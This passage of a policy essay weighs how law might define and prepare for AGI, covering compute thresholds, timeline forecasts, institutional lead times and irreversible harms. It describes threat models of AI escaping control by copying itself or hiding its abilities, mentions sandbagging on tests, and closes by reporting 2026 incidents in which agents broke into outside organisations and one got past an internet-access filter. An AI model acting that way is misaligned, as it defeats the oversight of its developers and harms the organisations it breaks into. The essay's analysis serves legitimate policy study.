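They had commercial reasons for doing this, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the episode doesn't prove that AGI can't be a legal trigger. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because there were only two parties, both had excellent lawyers, and they could agree on any definition they liked. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. In the original arrangement, OpenAI filled most of these roles. The expert panel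 was an improvement that a government could copy, but it would still have needed a standard to apply.

### What legislators measure instead

The main laws on advanced AI start from the computing power used to train a system, not from whether it matches a human.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
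| California's SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical safety incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same as California's | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |

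Compute is useful to officials because it gives them earlier notice than any test of intelligence. A company has to plan its compute before training begins and can estimate the total from the number of chips and the length of the run. A large data centre is also hard to hide.

Training compute is only loosely related to danger. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is right, that model used about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. GPT-4 is weak by 2026 standards, so the EU's threshold now covers models that are unlikely to add much risk. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, an ability that first took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 2 × 10²⁵ after two years, well under California's threshold.

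Compute thresholds can also miss large gains in capability, as DeepSeek's models show. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, the version trained to reason, needed only modest further training, but Sinha and colleagues found that it could complete far longer tasks in one turn. That gain would not have triggered either law. Training compute also doesn't reflect the difference between Astra's two scores, because that difference came from the harness, after training was over.

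Legislators knew that compute was a rough guide. California counts the compute a developer uses to fine-tune or otherwise modify a model, and its technology department must recommend updates to the definitions. The EU only presumes that a model above its compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. A company can argue that its model lacks them, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, taking account of test results and the number of users. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the category changes as those models improve, and nobody has to decide what counts as human-level capability.

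California uses compute to determine which developers have duties, and separately defines the risks they must look for. Large developers have to assess "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve something like expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. These are largely the dangers that the UN panel gives as reasons for regulating AGI. California lists them without defining AGI, and leaves companies to set the details in their own frameworks, including any if-then commitments.

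### Laws and speeches that name it

Some American legislation refers to AGI or superintelligence. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could lead to AGI. A vague term does little harm there, because the committee can study several definitions at once and no company breaks the law by picking the wrong one.

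The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further and defines artificial superintelligence. A system would have to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. This is closer to Glenn's idea of AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, because matching people is enough. But the bill's main duty, taking part in a federal testing programme, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that is easier to measure than superintelligence.

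President Trump's proposal in September 2026 to call all AI "super intelligence" further complicates the vocabulary, because the term would then cover even spam filters. His administration has since used the phrase for its voluntary accord with technology companies. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", although China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

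The campaign to ban superintelligence depends on distinguishing it from specialised AI, such as the systems that find tumours, which supporters say they want to keep. If the government uses the word for both, their slogan sounds like a demand to ban all AI, and a politician can announce a policy on super intelligence that has nothing to do with the systems they fear. The legal damage is smaller because a statute can define its terms however its drafters like. Congress could still restrict systems with particular abilities, whatever it called them. Supporters of a separate category would have to describe those abilities in each bill, which might improve the bills.

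### Vague categories in law

Defenders of an AGI category can fairly say that law is full of vague words. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, and it is useful even though people can argue about roller skates. Courts have decided for centuries whether drivers and doctors took reasonable care without listing everything that reasonable care requires. Officials might likewise recognise a clear case of AGI even if they couldn't say exactly where AGI begins.

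The standard of reasonable care works partly because courts apply it to thousands of cases, usually after the harm, when they can award damages. But there might be only a handful of borderline AGI systems, and the category is meant to allow action before any harm occurs. A company deciding whether to begin a training run that costs billions also needs to know whether the resulting system would count as AGI.

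Governments already apply vague standards to products before they are sold. The US Food and Drug Administration allows a new drug onto the market only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works. No formula defines that phrase. Congress gave the FDA, a specialist agency, the power to interpret it, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. Companies can learn what to expect from the guidance and precedents the agency has built up. A licensing body for AI could do the same, so vagueness alone is not enough reason to reject an AGI category.

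The legal standards for drugs, "safe" and "effective", are vague, but they describe what patients care about. An official who is unsure about a borderline drug can therefore ask whether it would do more good than harm. No similar question helps an official decide whether a system is AGI. If she asks whether the system could escape its developer's control or help to start a pandemic, she is regulating specific dangers rather than applying a definition of AGI.

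Supporters of a separate category could accept this and write those questions into the definition. Their law might presume that any model above a compute threshold belongs to the category, but let the developer rebut the presumption before an independent panel. The panel would check for abilities such as those in Glenn's shutdown test, using the best available harness and looking for signs that the system was failing on purpose. Borderline cases would still require judgement, and some systems would meet the definition even though they were worse than a schoolchild at recognising a tune.

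## How plausible and how near AGI is

Governments would need years to set up a licensing body for AGI, however that body defined AGI. Whether they should start now depends on whether developers can build AGI and how long that would take.

### Whether developers can build it

The oldest argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain. The brain is a physical organ that runs on about 20 watts, and evolution produced it without a plan. At least one arrangement of matter therefore has general intelligence, and it would be strange if no other arrangement could have it. People who think a machine could never be conscious can accept this argument, because AGI only has to perform as well as a person. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. One H100 chip performs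 about that many operations a second.

The case that AGI is near is weakest on software. The brain shows that AGI is possible in principle, but not that present methods lead to it. Similarly, the sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible, yet nobody has built a fusion power station that sells electricity.

The case that present methods could lead to AGI rests on recent trends. In 2023 the best AI systems could do only seconds-long AI research tasks. Chan and colleagues report that they now complete tasks that take experts hours to days, and that some tentative extrapolations suggest they will complete months-long projects by mid-2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) adds that Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic merges. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. That figure measures effort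 rather than results, so it includes time agents spend on hopeless ideas.

Trends can also stop. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises a report that an international committee of experts publishes every five years. The committee found that developers had made most of their recent progress by adding data and computing power, and were running into limits on both. Developers have kept going by giving models more time to reason, but another method may not be ready when this one runs out.

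Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is that errors compound, as in the fifty-step task: if each token has some chance of sending a model irretrievably off course, a long answer will almost certainly fail. Results from 2026 have badly weakened this argument. Agents now complete software tasks that take people many hours, often writing hundreds of thousands of tokens, so they must be correcting many of their mistakes.

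LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train the largest language models. This objection has held up better, since the most impressive results of 2026 are in software and mathematics. But it is weaker against a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks than against one that includes physical work such as plumbing.

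Other critics think AI's abilities are too uneven to amount to general intelligence. Some gaps have narrowed, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it hard to argue that these systems cannot cope with unfamiliar problems. Others remain, including the one between competent engineering and research findings that experts accept.

The results of 2026 have done least to answer the objection that AI systems don't learn from experience. After six months in a job, an employee knows which customers often complain and which forms go unread. A language model in the same job normally has only the notes that it or its users have kept. Good notes help a great deal, but it is unclear whether they can replace months of practice.

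Many researchers think these problems require new ideas. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a smaller October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 52 per cent of 103 researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and only 4 per cent said nobody can build it.

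A breakthrough need not be far away. In the same poll, 66 per cent said that AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18 per cent must believe this and also think that AGI requires a breakthrough. The 22 per cent who think AGI is already here show how loosely people use the term. The sample is too small to tell us much about researchers in general, but very few people still dispute that developers can plausibly build AGI. The serious disagreement is about when they will.

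### Four sets of forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, both groups estimated the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent.

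A question about the panel's future opinion is easy to settle, but the date given in answer also depends on how long the panel takes to agree. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks the panel will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for asking this kind of question, though a comment on it points out that researchers often ask such questions to get more honest answers.

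AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10 per cent response rate. It collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

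Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it later. By late July 2026, about 1,800 people had answered its question on "weakly general" AI, and about 1,900 had answered its question on the first general AI system. The weaker standard requires one system to pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stricter standard requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car.

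The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

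They changed their forecasts because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of their scenario. But METR would not be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure of 1.3 would remove much of the reason for the revision. Anthropic's redactions also make the estimate hard for outsiders to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most still expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

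| Forecast | What has to happen | Date of answers | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best humans | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
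| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most panellists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

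### Why the dates differ

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from asking about different events. An automated AI researcher has to master only one occupation, while AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it has to master every desk job, so its date depends on the profession that takes longest to master. The institute's definition also requires the system to be on sale, whereas a company could use an automated researcher privately for years.

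The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that their panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. There is an 80 per cent chance of that, so the overall probability of agreement by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent. Under the same assumption, the experts see a 75 per cent chance of agreement by 2065, or about 60 per cent overall. The date by which they give agreement an even chance overall therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

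Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The AI Impacts question is harder to satisfy than the Forecasting Research Institute's, since it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet its respondents gave a date eight years earlier than the institute's panel did, and they answered more than a year before the panel. They also thought machines would be able to do every task by 2042 but not every occupation until 2098, although an occupation presumably consists of tasks. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why these two dates are 56 years apart.

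Sarma and colleagues found that changing a question's wording can move the forecast date for AGI by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. They also note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A better definition of AGI would make forecasts easier to compare without resolving these disagreements.

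The institute's panel also gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Combining the experts' two median answers as before gives only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that some of these experts expect AI to transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. That helps Winter and Bullock's case, which is based on transformative AI.

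### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of AGI have a bad history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No forecast of AGI has yet been settled in a way that shows whose judgement to trust, so the best available check is how accurately people have forecast smaller steps.

Most of the recent forecasting errors on those steps have instead underestimated AI progress. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. An early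 version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Winter and Bullock compare forecasters' underestimates of AI test scores with the errors of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25 per cent a year. But forecasters who underestimate test scores are not necessarily underestimating AGI. They could be too pessimistic about every benchmark and still be right that lawyers and managers will be hard to replace.

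Between 2016 and 2024, the AI Impacts median forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 to 2042, cutting the expected wait from 45 years to 18. Individual forecasters have been less consistent. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that a group of them mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again at the start of 2026. A government that rewrote its plans each time would have reversed course twice in three years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and concluded that none seemed especially reliable, and that together they neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

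Even so, the range of respectable opinion has shifted, and a date that once seemed alarmingly early now counts as a sceptical forecast. Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled in her newsletter *Rising Tide* that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, while their opponents saw no sign of it for at least thirty. She thinks even the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* now gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as an example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

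### How long institutions take

Whether 2045 is soon depends on how long governments need to prepare. The time it took to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and pass the EU's AI Act gives some idea of how long that is.

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Governments approved its Statute in October 1956, and the Statute came into force in July 1957. The agency's board adopted its first safeguards, the rules inspectors use to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, in early 1961, a little over seven years after the speech. Those rules covered only small reactors.

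Ireland first proposed a measure against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly in 1958, and the Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, about twelve years after the first proposal and a little over eight years after the resolution.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026. Going from proposal to enforcement took more than five years, even though the EU already had a parliament, courts and a civil service.

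Successful cases make institution-building look faster than it is. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control over atomic energy, but the authority was never created. The first international atomic agency came eleven years after that proposal and had far weaker powers.

### The cost of waiting

Seven years is therefore a reasonable lead time for an example. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that it is as likely as not to arrive within M years. The chance that it arrives within t years is then:

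1 − 0.5^(t/M)

If governments start now, t is 7. If they wait five years before starting, t is 12.

| AGI's median arrival | AGI comes first if work starts now | AGI comes first if work starts in five years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 99% | almost 100% | under 1 percentage point |
| 6 years away | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 24 years away | 18% | 29% | 11 points |
| 50 years away | 9% | 15% | 6 points |

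In every row of the table, waiting raises the chance that AGI will arrive before the institution is ready. Even with a median of 24 years, which matches the expert panel's date of 2050, that chance is nearly one in five if governments begin today. Short timelines strengthen the case for starting now, but someone who rejects them can still accept it. In this model, waiting raises the chance most when the median is six or seven years away. If AGI is much closer than that, the institution will probably be late whatever governments do.

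Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI favours starting early. With a median of 24 years, that assumption implies a 31 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, whereas the panel's experts gave 25 per cent even when they assumed AGI would come before 2100. Waiting five years to start a seven-year project would do no harm if AGI were certain to be at least 20 years away, but such certainty is hard to justify given forecasters' record on smaller steps.

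Governments also can't tell from the calculation what work to start. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is hard to change once it is in place, so a bad early rule can be worse than a late one. The AI Act was nearly an example. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators were able to add them because they were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out nineteen months later. But much of the lead time goes into things that don't depend on the details of the rules, such as hiring experts, building secure laboratories and agreeing how to share information. Governments can start on these and leave the technical standards until they know more. Winter and Bullock's warning applies much more strongly to writing detailed licence conditions for AGI now.

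Advocates who promise that AGI is imminent also risk their credibility if it doesn't come, even if their judgement is excellent. If the median really is six years away, there is a 71 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived after three years, and opponents will say that the warnings were false. Advocates can reduce this risk by arguing from the row for 24 years, which doesn't require anyone to believe in AGI by 2030. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the protest group PauseAI US, takes a more radical position but similarly argues that anyone with a strong policy shouldn't need to revisit it after every small change in the forecasts.

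If AGI is only a year or two away, a seven-year project is almost useless for preparing for it. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* still thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines, partly because planning is easier when less will change before the plans are needed. For governments, concentrating on short timelines means choosing faster measures. In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI. By November it had become the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and it published its first test results in May 2024, thirteen months after the announcement. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is two years away, cutting a measure's lead time from seven years to one would reduce the chance that AGI arrives before the measure is ready from 91 per cent to 29 per cent.

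That is a good argument for giving money and powers to existing agencies first, but not for abandoning slower projects. If the shortest timelines prove wrong, a treaty begun today could still be ready in time. A late institution may also be better than none. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect almost thirteen years after that, when five countries already had nuclear weapons. Both could still be useful because the world had survived the years without them. The same would be true of a late AGI institution only if any harm done before it opened could still be repaired.

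## What could not be undone

An institution that opens late can still be useful if people can repair the harm that came before it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that, in a strict sense, any loss is irreversible because time runs one way. He also describes two narrower senses in which an act can be irreversible. It can take away choices that people may want later, or it can destroy something unique, such as a species.

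With AI, too, being able to reverse an action is different from being able to reverse its harm. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but if its main danger is that it finds flaws in old software, the danger shrinks as people fix the flaws. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, but if the model has already helped someone release a new virus, withdrawing it won't stop the epidemic.

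### Kinds of permanent change

The UN panel lists permanent loss of control over self-improving systems first among its fears. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, explains why people might be unable to unplug such a system. It could copy itself across the internet, so that shutting down one machine would not stop it. Companies might have connected it to power grids and financial networks, making it too disruptive to turn off. Or it might hide what it could do until it was too late. The paper treats keeping control of a system and giving it the right aims as separate problems. People who keep control of a system with bad aims can still correct it, so the worst outcome requires both failures.

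These arguments are about what a superintelligence could do, and the paper accepts that people might manage to switch one off. Copying is also physically limited for now, because a frontier model can't hide on a laptop as a computer virus can. It needs racks of expensive chips, whose owners may notice that someone else is using them. This limit weakens as smaller models improve.

To escape human control, a system would have to plan, hack and deceive well enough to defeat the people trying to stop it, but it wouldn't have to match people at most tasks. A narrow system that stayed under control might also lead to extinction by helping someone make a pathogen, although killing everyone is far harder than killing millions.

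A concentration of power could also become permanent. Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the successor had different aims, or soldiers refused to shoot. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these weaknesses. A regime could store an exact record of its aims, keep many backup copies, and give the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems loyal to those aims. It could check the systems against the stored originals and replace any that no longer matched. They think such a regime could last for millions of years if no outside power could destroy it.

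Locking in a regime permanently requires AGI, because the AI has to replace everyone whose refusal could bring the regime down. Without AGI, cheap surveillance could help a government survive for some extra decades, but not indefinitely. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in is technically feasible, which does not show that it is likely. Even Karnofsky, who relies on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, lists it among the weakest points of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

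Releasing model weights does not require AGI and has already happened many times, mostly without serious harm. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so the developer cannot ensure that its safeguards stay in place.

People could also lose their influence gradually, without any single event they would want to reverse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the fact that governments and companies need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that don't. Households then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

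Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. If voters asked the state to protect their jobs, companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend some of that money lobbying against it. People might also see no reason to object if they became wealthier for a time while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual result "effectively irreversible" and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

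Some evidence supports one link in this chain. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that states with large oil revenues tend to be less democratic, perhaps partly because they depend less on taxing their people. Other researchers dispute how strong the effect is. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in the scenario makes matters worse. People have organised against technologies before and sometimes redirected them, so he expects conflict and reversals instead of a steady slide. He adds that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause an abrupt social upheaval, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. His historical comparisons make resistance plausible, but they don't show whether it would succeed. A strike works because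 the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could reverse the process early on, while they still had that kind of leverage, but would find it harder every year.

Their scenario requires AI that outperforms people in almost every role, but it doesn't require a sudden leap or hostile AI. So the slowest of these changes is among those that most clearly require AGI. Jedlička also discusses a less demanding scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security failures, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society is too weak to withstand the next shock.

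| Permanent change | Could it happen without AGI? | Why people could not reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | In principle, through a narrow system that helped someone make a pathogen | Nobody would survive |
| Loss of control | Yes, if the system could plan, hack and deceive well enough | The system would defeat attempts to stop it |
| Concentration of power | For decades, but probably not indefinitely | Loyal machines would replace the people who might rebel |
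| Release of weights | Yes | Nobody could find every copy |
| Gradual dependence | In some industries, but not across society | People would have lost their bargaining power |

If these arguments hold, AGI has irreversible consequences of its own. But a law that applied only to AGI would not cover open-weight models that could help someone make a pathogen, which may be the nearest of these dangers.

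### The value of waiting

A decision that nobody can reverse may be worth postponing even when it looks profitable. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, worked this out for choices such as whether to build on wild land. A developer who clears a forest now removes the choice to keep it later, whereas waiting leaves both choices open. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

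Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is a 90 per cent chance that the model is harmless, in which case publishing it brings a benefit of 10. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a loss of 60. The expected value of publishing now is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend publishing, since 3 is better than nothing. But suppose that a delay costs 1 and reveals whether the model is dangerous. The company then publishes only a harmless model, and the expected value is:

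0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

If the delay reveals nothing, the company faces the same gamble but has lost 1 by waiting, which leaves 2. Waiting is much better than publishing now if the company learns the truth, and worse if it learns nothing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) makes the same point about the original model, in which the option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

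Waiting can be worthwhile even if the delay might not reveal the truth. If q is the chance that it does, the expected value of waiting is 2 + 6q, which is more than 3 whenever q is above one sixth. The same formula applies to a safety test that catches a proportion q of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A test that misses half of them is still worth waiting for, because the expected value is 5.

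The result also depends on the loss being permanent. If the company could withdraw a dangerous model after it had done only 5 units of harm, publishing at once would be worth 8.5, more than waiting. This is why a company can reasonably offer a model through its own servers sooner than it would publish the weights.

People who disagree about slowing AI down often disagree about q without saying so. Amodei's preference for slowing down now rather than in 2023, for instance, amounts to believing that q has risen. Someone who thinks that tests can't reveal how a model will behave in the real world should expect to learn very little from more months of testing, so their sensible choices are to publish without delay or not at all.

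Waiting can also cause permanent losses. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of climate change, where governments could delay expensive controls until the science improved, but the planet would keep warming in the meantime. Irreversibility also doesn't favour caution in every mathematical model. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it does so more widely than economists had recognised, but not if people are too unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

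A rival changes the calculation most. Suppose there is a chance r that another company publishes an equivalent model before the first company finishes its tests. If that happens, the public faces the original gamble anyway and also bears the loss from the delay. Waiting for a test that reveals the truth is now worth 8 − 6r to the public, which is still better than publishing at once as long as r is below five sixths.

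If the rival publishes first, the rival gets the benefit of 10 and the company is left with −7, even if the company cares about the whole loss of 60 as much as the public does. Waiting is therefore worth 8 − 15r to the company, so it will publish first if r is above one third. When r is between one third and five sixths, waiting is best for the public but not for the company. A law or an agreement that bound both companies would remove this conflict.

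### Weak and strong precaution

Governments have a general rule for uncertain and possibly permanent harm, the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a range of versions. The weak one appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof.

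Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version of the precautionary principle, since people buy smoke alarms without first proving that their house will catch fire. He rejects the strong version because it forbids every choice, including doing nothing. If a government must avoid any step that might cause serious harm, it can't allow a new medicine that might have side effects, but it can't ban the medicine either, since patients might die without it. He argues that people miss this problem because they look at only some of the risks.

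The weak version of the precautionary principle allows governments to act without being certain, but doesn't specify what they should do. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he added that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. A government can do this by hiring people who can test AI models.

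*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already requires precaution against the threat AI might pose to human survival. It compares today's dispute to the climate negotiations of 1991, when small island states said they couldn't wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Governments have since extended the precautionary principle to chemicals and biotechnology, and in 2024 an international tribunal said that states must apply it to greenhouse gases that pollute the sea. But the paper acknowledges that the principle's exact meaning is unclear and that some lawyers confine it to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general rule. Even if the principle covers AI, its wording in the Rio Declaration would support cheap measures such as monitoring much more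 readily than a ban.

Supporters of a ban sometimes argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock call this argument theoretically sound, but reply that the benefits of AI might also be infinite if it could prevent extinction.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad also creates a mathematical problem, because a 10 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance of it then have the same infinite expected harm. The argument therefore gives no reason to reduce the risk from one to the other. Treating the harm as very large but finite avoids this problem. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people now alive, so reducing its probability by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, and many more if one also counts the people who would otherwise have been born.

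These numbers can be used to weigh the objection that delay also does permanent harm. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and a cure that arrived a year late would not save those who died in the meantime. If AGI cured cancer as soon as it arrived, and cancer and extinction were the only things at stake, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. That reduction would be easy to achieve if the chance is 10 per cent and researchers can use the year well, but impossible if the chance is only one in 10,000 or a less careful developer builds AGI during the year.

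Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They think a government that treats AI as abnormal will treat the next powerful digital technology the same way, and so gain a permanent say over what people can "build, publish, and research". Their own examples are mixed evidence that such control lasts. American officials gave up most of the encryption controls, but Americans came to accept the surveillance that followed dynamite.

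Setting an expiry date for a power doesn't guarantee that it will lapse. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 a four-year limit, but kept renewing some of them until 2020. Restrictions could also contribute to one of the dangers that justify them, a lasting concentration of power, if a licensing regime left one government in sole control of the strongest AI. This objection is much stronger against a secret national project than against a rule that makes companies report their test results, because a legislature can repeal a reporting rule without losing control of anything.

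### Agents that reached outside systems

Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control, but in 2026 developers temporarily lost control of some AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, which dated back to April.

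OpenAI acted faster on a smaller incident in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It later said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

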